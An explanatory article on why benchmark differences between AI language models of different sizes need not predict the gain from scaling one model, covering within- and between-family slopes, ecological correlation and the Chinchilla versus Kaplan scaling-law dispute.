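# Predicting the effect of scaling one AI model from benchmark results across models

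## What is being compared and what is being predicted

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, often release a model in several sizes together with a table of test scores, in which the larger models usually score higher. The table is a cross-sectional comparison, meaning that it compares different models, each measured once. Many readers, however, use it to predict the effect of changing one model. They expect that making a particular model bigger would improve its score by about as much as the scores in the table differ.

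In a typical benchmark table, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro scores of 69.4 percent for the Gemma 4 model with 4.5 billion parameters and 85.2 percent for the one with 31 billion. MMLU-Pro is a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Another developer, whose own 4.5-billion-parameter model also scores about 69 percent, might read the table and expect a version seven times as large to score roughly 16 points higher. Whether it should expect this depends on what else differs between the two Gemma models and on what the developer means by a larger version.

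### Parameters, tokens, compute, loss and scores

A language model is a program that predicts text. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Loss is the average error of these predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over a body of text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of about 13.5 percent.

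Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training software works out how each parameter should change. For N parameters and D training tokens, that gives

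C ≈ 6 × N × D

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same rule. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained each Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens. By this rule, training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Scale here means the amount of compute used in training. People often use the parameter count as shorthand for it, which can mislead. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 14 trillion training tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model and only 2 trillion for the 1-billion one, so the larger model has 27 times the parameters but used about 190 times the compute. Parameters can also be counted in different ways. One Gemma 4 model has 8 billion parameters in total but an "effective" count of 4.5 billion, because Google leaves out a large lookup table. Mixture-of-experts models use only some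 of their parameters for any one token. One such Gemma 4 model has 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Most published scores are for models that developers have tuned, after the long run on general text (pre-training), to follow instructions and often to reason in writing before answering. A model's recipe is everything about how it is made apart from its scale, including this tuning, the data, the architecture and the settings of the training algorithm. The developer in the example wants to know the response to scale, which is the change in score that more scale would cause with the recipe held fixed.

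### Four meanings of scaling one model

"Scaling our model" can describe four different projects.

Scaling a model usually means training a larger one from scratch with the same recipe, but with more parameters and perhaps more tokens. The Qwen3 base models, before any later tuning, come fairly close to this. They range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were all trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, and their MMLU-Pro scores rise at every step, from 24.7 to 65.5. The best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) changes with size, so the Qwen Team used fitted formulas to choose a learning rate and batch size for each model. Keeping the same recipe therefore means keeping the rule for choosing the settings, and that rule has to be good at every size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random settings on small models and found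 that 7.9 percent of them came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A careless search therefore tends to hurt the smallest models most, which makes the gain from size look bigger than it is.

Models released under one family name often differ in how they were trained as well as in size. For example, the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen3 went through four stages of tuning, while the dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) from 0.6 to 14 billion learned to imitate the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. The Qwen Team reports that imitation gave small models better results than reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. So the gap between the 14- and 32-billion chat models is probably narrower than it would be if both had gone through the full process. *CroissantMiner* (2026),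 which tests how well models extract descriptions of datasets from research papers, used Qwen3 to isolate size, since comparing across families would mix size with data and design. The composite score rose from 0.376 at 4 billion parameters to 0.528 at 32 billion. This comparison is better than one between companies' models, but if these were the chat versions, as the task suggests, the tuning also changes between 14 and 32 billion.

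The Gemma 4 table has the same weakness. The 4.5-billion-parameter model processes audio, unlike the 31-billion-parameter model, and the two also differ in the size of their image components and in parts of their text architecture. These differences may matter little on MMLU-Pro, but the 16-point gap still does not isolate the effect of scale, even for Google's own recipe.

A developer can keep training its existing model instead of starting again, which increases the token count but not the parameter count. By the 6ND rule, doubling the tokens takes as much compute as doubling the parameters, but it may not bring the same benefit. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when one of the two grows and the other does not. They also found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training, so a developer can learn something about the effect of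 further training from its own model alone. Reinforcement learning is a different kind of further training. It raised the score of Qwen3's largest model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps on just under 4,000 problems with checkable answers. That gain is almost no help in predicting what another 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text would have done.

The weights can also stay exactly as they are while the model gets more compute for each answer, usually by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first. The effect can be very large. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives two AIME 2024 scores for the 32-billion model: 31.0 when it answers directly and 81.4 when it reasons first. No training took place between the two measurements, so none of those 50 points is a response to scale. Answering effort can also distort a comparison of sizes. In *From Small to Large*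 (2026), a study of medical questions, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters led its 9-billion sibling by only 1.4 points on multiple choice, because the smaller model had its reasoning mode on and the larger one did not. With reasoning off for both, the lead was 4.3 points. (The larger model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it is arguable which of the two is larger.)

The last case is a successor, a new product that keeps the name but changes the recipe. Gemma 4's 4.5-billion-parameter model scores slightly above the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on MMLU-Pro, 69.4 against 67.6, though it also has a reasoning mode that Gemma 3 lacked. Qwen gives a cleaner example because both scores come from base models under one test procedure. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model scores 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter model scores 58.1. The newer generation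 had twice as many training tokens, so the 6ND rule gives the two models similar compute, slightly lower for the newer one, and the seven-point improvement came without an increase in scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on new methods of tuning a smaller model.

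Each kind of data bears on some of these projects and is silent about others.

| Kind of data | What differs between the measurements | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| A ladder: models trained on purpose at several sizes with one recipe | Parameters, tokens or both | The larger sibling, up to the largest size trained |
| Checkpoints: copies of one model saved partway through training | Tokens seen so far | Longer training |
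| One finished model run at several levels of effort | Compute used when answering | More answering compute |
| A released model family | Size, and often tokens, architecture and tuning | The larger sibling, as far as the recipes match |
| Successive products from one company | Recipe, usually scale, often answering effort | The successor |
| A leaderboard of many companies' models | All of the above | None of the four by itself |

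### Forecasting a score and estimating an effect

Scaling a model from 4.5 to 31 billion parameters means training a new model from its own random initialization, rather than enlarging the existing set of weights. The response to scale is therefore a difference between two models, only one of which exists when the prediction is needed. The other is a counterfactual, the model that the same recipe would have produced with more compute.

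König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write such differences in the notation that statisticians use for medical treatments:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe for making the model, a is a change to it, y is an outcome such as a benchmark score, ∅ means no change, and E is an average over the random variation between training runs. The paper counts size as part of the recipe, but if scale is kept separate, a stands for "more scale" and ψ for everything else. Because ψ appears in both terms, the formula gives the effect of scale for a given recipe, not a single effect for all recipes. A developer who uses the Gemma slope is therefore assuming that its own recipe has the same slope.

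The same proportional increase in size does not always add the same number of points in different model families. *SimBench* (2025), which measures how well language models simulate human behavior, tested Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 32 and 72 billion, a 2.25-fold increase in each case. The score rose by 3.85 points for Qwen2.5 but only 0.29 for Gemma 3, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. Because the two pairs start at different sizes, this does not prove that the recipes respond differently at equal scale, but a developer who used either family's gain to predict the other's would have been badly wrong.

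Forecasting the score of the next released model is easier in one respect, because the forecaster does not need to know why scores rise. Suppose each new generation of a company's models uses ten times the compute of the last, which adds 4 points on a benchmark, and better data, which adds another 6. Someone who extends the trend in past releases will correctly predict a gain of 10 points each time. But a developer who attributes the whole trend to compute, and uses ten times as much without improving its data, will gain only 4. Conversely, someone who knew the effect of scale perfectly but considered nothing else would have predicted that GPT-5, which had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, would be the weaker model.

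The two problems are easy to confuse. tmychow's newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a relation between compute and benchmark performance to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released over eight months in sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The post then used that relation to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute, found GPT-4.5 on or above the line, and concluded that scaling still works. The relation did well as a forecast of GPT-4.5's score, but it is much weaker as an estimate of the effect of compute at OpenAI. GPT-4.5 is a successor to GPT-4, so a smaller effect of compute combined with two years of better data and tuning would have produced the same score.

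Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, are more cautious about this kind of extrapolation. They give each model family its own slope and starting level, and note that a line fitted to one family is valid only for the scaling strategy that family used. Most families have only three to five sizes to fit, which is partly why the paper pools about a hundred released models into an observational scaling law.

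Developers want to know the response to scale before they pay for a large training run. They estimate it from small runs because, as Lourie and colleagues point out, experiments already cost more than the final run. Forecasters use it to turn expected spending on compute into expected abilities. Safety evaluators want to know what a larger model might be able to do before anyone trains it, and some already fit trends across released models. For example, *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task AI models can complete without written reasoning, and relates its results for openly available models to their parameters, layers and pre-training compute. A trend that mixes the effects of scale and recipe is enough for a forecaster who cares only about next year's products, but a developer deciding whether to buy ten times the compute needs to know the effect of scale alone.

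## Why differences between models need not match the effect of scaling one

Suppose several companies have each released a family of models, and an analyst plots every model's benchmark score against its training compute and finds that a rising straight line fits well. The slope correctly describes how scores differ with compute across these models. It equals the gain one company would get from more compute only if companies with more compute don't also tend to have better or worse training recipes.

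### Slopes within and between families

Write y for a model's benchmark score, x for the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, and f for the family it belongs to. A simple equation for the scores is

y = a_f + b·x + error

The intercept a_f covers everything in a family's recipe that raises or lowers its scores by the same amount at every size. The slope b is the response to scale, meaning the number of points that ten times the compute adds when the recipe stays fixed. For now, every family has the same b.

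An analyst who knows each model's family can estimate b by comparing each model only with others in its family, which gives the slope within families. The analyst could instead average x and y over each family and fit a line to the averages, which gives the slope between families. Fitting one line to all the models, regardless of family, gives the pooled slope.

The pooled slope is the sum of the products of the deviations of x and y from their overall means, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of x. Each model's deviation in x has two parts: its distance from its family's mean, and the distance of the family's mean from the overall mean. The same is true of y. When the analyst adds up the products over a family, the terms that mix the two parts cancel. Both sums therefore split into a part within families and a part between them, and the result is

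b_pooled = (1 − ψ)·b_within + ψ·b_between

where ψ is the share of the variance in x that lies between the family means. Sanders and Konold (2023), in *X Matters Too*, give this formula for grouped data of any kind and call the result a "blended slope."

Here is an invented example with three families.

| Family | x (log of compute) | Scores | Mean x | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21, 22, 23 | 30, 35, 40 | 22 | 35 |
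| B | 22, 23, 24 | 45, 50, 55 | 23 | 50 |
| C | 23, 24, 25 | 60, 65, 70 | 24 | 65 |

Within every family, ten times the compute adds 5 points. The family means rise by 15 points for each one-unit increase in x. The squared deviations of x add up to 6 within families and 6 between them, so ψ is one half and the pooled slope is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10. The developer of family A, whose largest model scores 40, would use this slope to predict a score of 50 with ten times the compute, but the actual score would be 45.

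The pooled line fits well, accounting for 80 percent of the variance in the scores, even though it overstates the gain from scaling a model. A line fitted to only each company's largest model would fit even better and overstate the gain more. Those models score 40, 55 and 70 at x = 23, 24 and 25, which gives a perfectly straight line with a slope of 15, three times the true gain.

The extra points come from the intercepts, which are −75 for family A, −65 for B and −55 for C. A company whose models average ten times the compute of another's also has a recipe worth 10 points more, so the slope between families is 5 + 10. The pooled slope includes half of those 10 points because ψ is one half. If the intercepts were unrelated to compute, the pooled slope would be right on average, however much the families differed in quality. The pooled slope can also be too low, since companies with less compute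 may work harder on their data. If the intercepts fell by 10 points per step instead of rising, the pooled slope would be zero, and an analyst might conclude that scaling does nothing, although every family gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in compute.

Such reversals occur in real data. Snijders (2009), in *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis*, shows one from a study of 260 bank employees in 31 work groups. Employees with more control over their jobs than others in their group reported slightly fewer symptoms of poor psychological health (a correlation of −0.19), but groups with more control on average had more symptoms (+0.31). The correlation across all employees, ignoring groups, was −0.05, which describes neither pattern.

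An analyst who knows which family each model belongs to can correct the estimate by subtracting each family's mean from its values of x, which leaves only the variation within families. Giving each family its own intercept has the same effect. The common random-intercept model instead treats the families' intercepts as draws from a bell curve. Unless the analyst also centers x on the family means, some of the variation between families still affects the slope. Suppose each family has three models and half of the variation that x leaves unexplained lies between families. By the formula in Sanders and Konold, ψ then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the estimate from 10 to 7, which is still 2 points too high. The error shrinks as the families get larger, but most model families have only a few sizes.

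Even a correct slope within families measures the effect of scale only to the extent that the models in each family were trained the same way. For example, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat models were tuned differently, and centering the data within families does not remove that difference from the slope.

### Benchmarks that correlate without rising together

Similarly, even if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on another, scaling a model enough to raise its score on the first may not raise its score on the second. Two small examples show why. Let x again be scale, let q be the quality of a model's data and tuning, and suppose that x and q are independent across models.

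In the first example, the scores on two benchmarks are

y₁ = x + q and y₂ = q

where x has a variance of 1 and q a variance of 4. The covariance of the two scores is 4, because q is all they share. Their variances are 5 and 4, so the correlation is 4/√20, or about 0.89. Most readers would take a correlation that high as a sign that the two benchmarks move together. Yet a developer who scales its model with q fixed will raise the first score and leave the second exactly where it was.

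In the second example, quality helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other:

y₁ = x + q and y₂ = x − q

This could happen if q were a style of tuning that improved conversation at the expense of recall. The covariance is then the variance of x minus the variance of q. If the variances are equal, the correlation is zero and progress on one benchmark appears unrelated to progress on the other, even though scaling raises both scores by the same amount. If the variance of q were four times that of x, the correlation would be −0.6, and scaling would still raise both scores.

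The general case makes the source of the trouble plain. If y₁ = b₁x + c₁q and y₂ = b₂x + c₂q, the covariance is

b₁b₂·var(x) + c₁c₂·var(q)

Scaling a model changes its scores in proportion to b₁ and b₂, regardless of the variances. But the correlation depends heavily on the variances, which describe the models companies happened to build. If the first example used models with more similar recipes, so that the variance of q were 0.25 instead of 4, the correlation would drop from 0.89 to 0.45, even though each model would respond to scale just as before.

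A general factor is the single dimension that best summarizes how models differ across many benchmarks. It could reflect scale, data quality or both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tests one way of separating them, by including model size in the analysis as a cause of the underlying abilities.

### When the inference does hold

A developer can safely use the gain from scale seen across other companies' models to predict the gain from scaling its own if four conditions hold. First, scores rise with scale at the same rate under its training recipe as under theirs. Second, nothing else that affects scores rises or falls with scale across their models. Third, the benchmark measures the same thing in small models as in large ones. Fourth, the planned model lies within the range of scales the data cover, or on a curve whose form is already known.

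The equation above assumed a common slope, which the *SimBench* results already put in doubt. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how slopes differ for safety probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect, for example, whether a statement is true. On that task, the probe's error fell along a power law in model size in all five families they studied, but at different rates. Each doubling of size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3. At these rates, a tenfold increase in size would remove about 60 percent of the error for Qwen3.5 and about 21 percent for Ministral-3. Probe error is not a benchmark score, and some of the families had only two or three sizes, too few to estimate a slope reliably. Still, a developer who used the Qwen3.5 rate to predict the effect of scaling a recipe like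 Ministral-3's would expect nearly three times the actual improvement. A family's own smaller models gave better predictions. When Wu and Wei fitted their laws to those models, the predicted error for the next larger model was within 0.02 of the actual error in 72 percent of cases.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked at the same issue in more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They measured scale by the logarithm of the parameter count and let the slope vary with the benchmark, the architecture, the contributor who submitted the model and the type of tuning. Their reliability figure for the average slope is

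R = β² / (β² + variance of the slopes around β)

where β is the average slope. For ordinary benchmark scores it came to 0.53, which means that the standard deviation of the slopes is about 94 percent of the average slope. If the slopes followed a bell curve, about one in seven would be negative. Part of this spread comes from differences between benchmarks, some of which respond to size more than others, so it overstates how much recipes differ on any one test.

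In the same study, the slope for the general factor had a reliability of 0.97, so gains in overall ability may carry over between kinds of models much better than gains on a single benchmark. However, a stable slope does not necessarily measure the causal effect of scaling. If larger models in every group also had better data, the slope would be similar across groups but would overstate that effect in all of them.

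Analysts could fit a separate slope for each family instead of assuming a common one. But most families have so few sizes that separate intercepts and slopes are hard or even impossible to estimate, as *Sloth* (2024), a paper on predicting benchmark scores across families, points out. Pooling data across families solves this problem but requires assuming a common slope.

Confounders, which vary with scale and also affect scores, are harder to rule out because companies publish little about their data. Release date is a likely confounder, since later models usually have both more compute and better methods. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor behind a set of benchmarks. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this drop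 is uncertain, since it was 24.1 points instead of 14.9 when the analysis counted each base model once. The drop is also hard to interpret because compute has grown over time, so adjusting scores for date alone removes some of the real effect of scale.

Exposure to the test questions is another possible confounder. Larger models often train on more text, some of which may contain benchmark questions. *LeakScale* (2026) measured the effect of this exposure by training models with and without the test tasks, while keeping the amount of other training the same. Exposure to the exact tasks raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the subject. In the invented example above, ten times the compute added 5 points, so a difference in exposure could easily be mistaken for an effect of scale. In a real comparison, this depends on whether the larger models saw more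 of the test, which outsiders usually cannot find out.

A check for confounders sometimes finds none. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) relates model size to how models judge moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The analysis gave each model family its own intercept and slope, and adding release date did not improve the fit. The residuals after accounting for size had almost no correlation with release date (0.047). This is some evidence that the differences in judgment came from size and not from general progress, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect.

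Differences between models can predict the effect of scaling one only if the benchmark measures the same thing at every scale. A very small model may fail a multiple-choice chemistry question because it does not reliably answer with a single letter, and a larger one because it lacks the chemistry knowledge. The first few points of improvement then reflect better formatting, and the rest reflect knowledge. Training recipes can improve the two separately, so a slope from small models of one family may be a poor guide to large models of another. Psychologists say that such a test lacks measurement invariance. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, treat this problem as separate from whether abilities are related in the same way within one person as across many.

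The choice of curve also matters more the further a prediction extends beyond the data. An S-shaped logistic curve fits family C's scores of 60, 65 and 70 almost exactly as well as a straight line does. At x = 29, four tenfold increases beyond the largest model, the line predicts 90 and the curve about 85. By x = 32 the line has passed 100, which no model can score. Data from inside the range cannot show which form is right, so a long extrapolation needs some other reason to trust one. For loss, one candidate is the power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, but a score is a different quantity and need not follow the same curve.

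### Earlier versions in sociology and psychology

Sociologists faced this problem before anyone trained a language model. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* criticized using statistics about places to draw conclusions about the people who live there. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to show how much a correlation between groups, which he called an ecological correlation, could differ from the correlation between individuals.

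In his most striking case, about 9.9 percent of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of those born in the country. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. Yet states with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.526 between the two percentages across the 48 states. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was better educated. In the regression, those states had low intercepts for illiteracy, which outweighed the effect of foreign birth.

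Robinson also gave the general relation. Rearranged, it is the counterpart for correlations of the slope formula:

r = η_x·η_y·r_between + √(1 − η_x²)·√(1 − η_y²)·r_within

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r_between is the ecological correlation, and r_within is the average correlation inside the groups. The quantities η_x² and η_y² are the shares of the variance in x and y that lie between groups, so η_x² is the same as ψ. Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. He wrote that the two could be equal in theory, but only under conditions far from those in ordinary data.

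The correlation also depends on how the data are grouped. Robinson's correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the census's nine large regions. Averaging over larger groups removes more of the individual variation and leaves the differences between places. Comparing companies by their average or best model has a similar effect, which is why the flagship models in the invented example fell on a perfect line.

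Even Robinson's individual correlation compared different people, each measured once, so it did not show what would happen if one person changed. Peter Molenaar's *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) addresses this problem using ergodicity, an idea from statistical physics. A process is ergodic if the statistics of many subjects at one moment match those of a single subject followed over time. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* shows how demanding this condition is with the example of smoking. If smoking were ergodic and 20 percent of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20 percent of their life.

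Variation between people matches variation within a person only if two conditions hold. Every person must follow the same laws of change (homogeneity), and each person's average and other statistics must stay constant over time (stationarity). In *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, Borsboom and Haslbeck interpret Molenaar as saying that results from one kind of analysis rarely transfer to the other. For example, *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that correlations between fear and avoidance were always positive when researchers compared people, but when they followed individuals over time, some showed no correlation and a few showed a negative one. Those few seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

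Homogeneity carries over to language models fairly directly, as the assumption that all recipes respond to scale in the same way. Stationarity does not, because a developer scales a model to change its score and so should not expect the average to stay constant. But the developer only needs to predict the change in score for a given change in compute, which is less than the full match between one model's pattern of variation and the pattern across models that Molenaar's conditions would guarantee. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a comparison between models will transfer, but it may still transfer when his conditions aren't met.

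### Recipes can be run again

The comparison with people leaves out that AI developers can train the same recipe at two scales and measure the effect of scale directly, while nobody can raise the same child twice, once in Ohio and once in Alabama. *LeakScale* takes this approach to studying exposure to test data. It varies this one factor on purpose instead of inferring its effect from models that differ in many ways.

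Developers can check the assumption of a common slope. A developer who wants to borrow a slope from another model family can train its own recipe at a few small sizes and see whether the gains match. If the slopes of any two recipes differ at small scale, there is little reason to trust a pooled slope at large scale.

The check has limits. Agreement at small sizes does not guarantee agreement at the size that matters, because slopes can diverge later and what a benchmark measures can change. The largest runs cost too much to repeat just to settle a statistical question. Outsiders usually lack the data and training code to rerun a commercial recipe, so they have to rely on the models that companies release. The developer of family A, by contrast, can see before paying for a run at x = 24 that its own models at x = 21, 22 and 23 gain 5 points for each tenfold increase.

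## Training one recipe at several sizes

A developer can train models of several sizes (a ladder) with its own recipe and fit a scaling law to the results, instead of using a slope estimated from other companies' models. A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's loss or score as a function of scale. The ladder studies described here predict loss, and predicting benchmark accuracy is a separate step.

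Training one recipe at several sizes prevents differences between companies' recipes from distorting the estimated slope, but other errors can still distort it. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 each trained models of many different sizes and reached very different conclusions about how to use a large training budget, for reasons that only became clear in 2024.

### Finding the best size for a budget

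Under the 6ND rule, a large model trained on few tokens can take the same compute as a small model trained on many. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) looked for the best split between model size and tokens by training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

In their most direct analysis, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each one just enough tokens to use the budget up. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they had seen too little text, so a plot of loss against size formed a valley. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes:

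N_opt ∝ C^a

The estimated exponent a was 0.49, or 0.50 when they instead searched the full training curves for the lowest loss at each amount of compute. With an exponent of one half, the best way to use a hundred times the compute is to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens.

The last step is to extrapolate. DeepMind had spent about 5.8 × 10²³ operations training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. That is about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. For that budget, the power laws gave a best size of between 60 and 70 billion parameters, so Gopher was about four times too large.

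### A formula for loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to the final losses of all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the D term is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

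For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

These are the parameter and token counts of Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its results. For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by about 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by about 0.09.

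The formula also implies a best split of a fixed budget between parameters and tokens. Loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and solving for N gives the exponent a = β/(α + β). With the constants above, the paper reports that a is about 0.46. This is slightly below the 0.49 and 0.50 from the other analyses, but at large budgets it leads to about 70 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

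*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to the original fitting software, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the token term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. DeepMind had not released its data, so the team recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper by converting the color of each dot into a loss. After dropping five outliers, they refitted the formula and got a = 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two analyses.

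The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported such a narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that this precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
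| Predicted fall in loss from ten times that compute, split evenly | 0.067 | 0.053 |

The last two rows, which are calculated from the constants, matter most to a developer. The two fits differ by less than 3 percent in the loss they predict for Chinchilla, but by more than a quarter in the improvement they predict from further scaling. They give different estimates of how much of the remaining loss no amount of compute can remove. A scaling law can therefore predict the next model's loss almost correctly and still give a poor estimate of the improvement from adding compute.

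The refit has its own uncertainty. Reading losses from colors is accurate only to about 0.01, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the raw measurements from the fixed-budget runs were never published, so later refits use the same recovered points. The advice on how to split a budget seems more reliable than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and results in various ways and concluded that the advice still holds.

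### The projection that failed

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of several sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Their raw estimate was 0.88, which they lowered to correct for having used the same batch size in every run.

Under the 0.73 rule, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train a model with about five times the parameters on only about twice the tokens. The difference between this rule and one with an exponent of 0.50 grows as compute increases. With a thousand times the compute, the best model size grows 155-fold under the 0.73 rule and 32-fold under the 0.50 rule.

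Developers allocated their compute accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and only 270 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws could not hold indefinitely. If the number of training tokens grows that slowly, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that their data law allows for so little text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, and warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Their own experiments used far less compute than that, but Gopher's training compute was within a factor of two of the estimate.

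DeepMind tested the competing advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text datasets, and scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0. But the two models also differed in their optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), tokenizer and mix of data, so the gap does not come only from how compute was split between model size and amount of data. DeepMind also ran a more controlled test, training a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a 4.7-billion-parameter model with 10²¹ operations each and the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model, which was close to the size Hoffmann's team recommended, reached the lower loss.

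### Why the two ladders disagreed

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that the learning-rate schedule accounts for little of the gap, though Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed it. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and the OpenAI team had used one long schedule for every model instead of fitting it to the length of each run.

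They began with a close imitation of the 2020 procedure and corrected one thing at a time, re-estimating the exponent a after each correction. Their more than 900 training runs covered 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

| Procedure, with corrections added in order | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 procedure | 0.835 | 0.864 |
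| Count the compute in the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. The OpenAI team left this layer out when counting parameters and compute. The layer makes up about 8 percent of the largest model in Porian's set and 94 percent of the smallest. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

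Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The OpenAI team had set it to 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best number of tokens was close to that or lower, so warmup took up much or all of a small model's training. Extra tokens helped models get past this stage, so tiny models trained for a long time looked like the best use of a small budget. Large budgets were not affected, so the best model size appeared to rise steeply with budget. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters.

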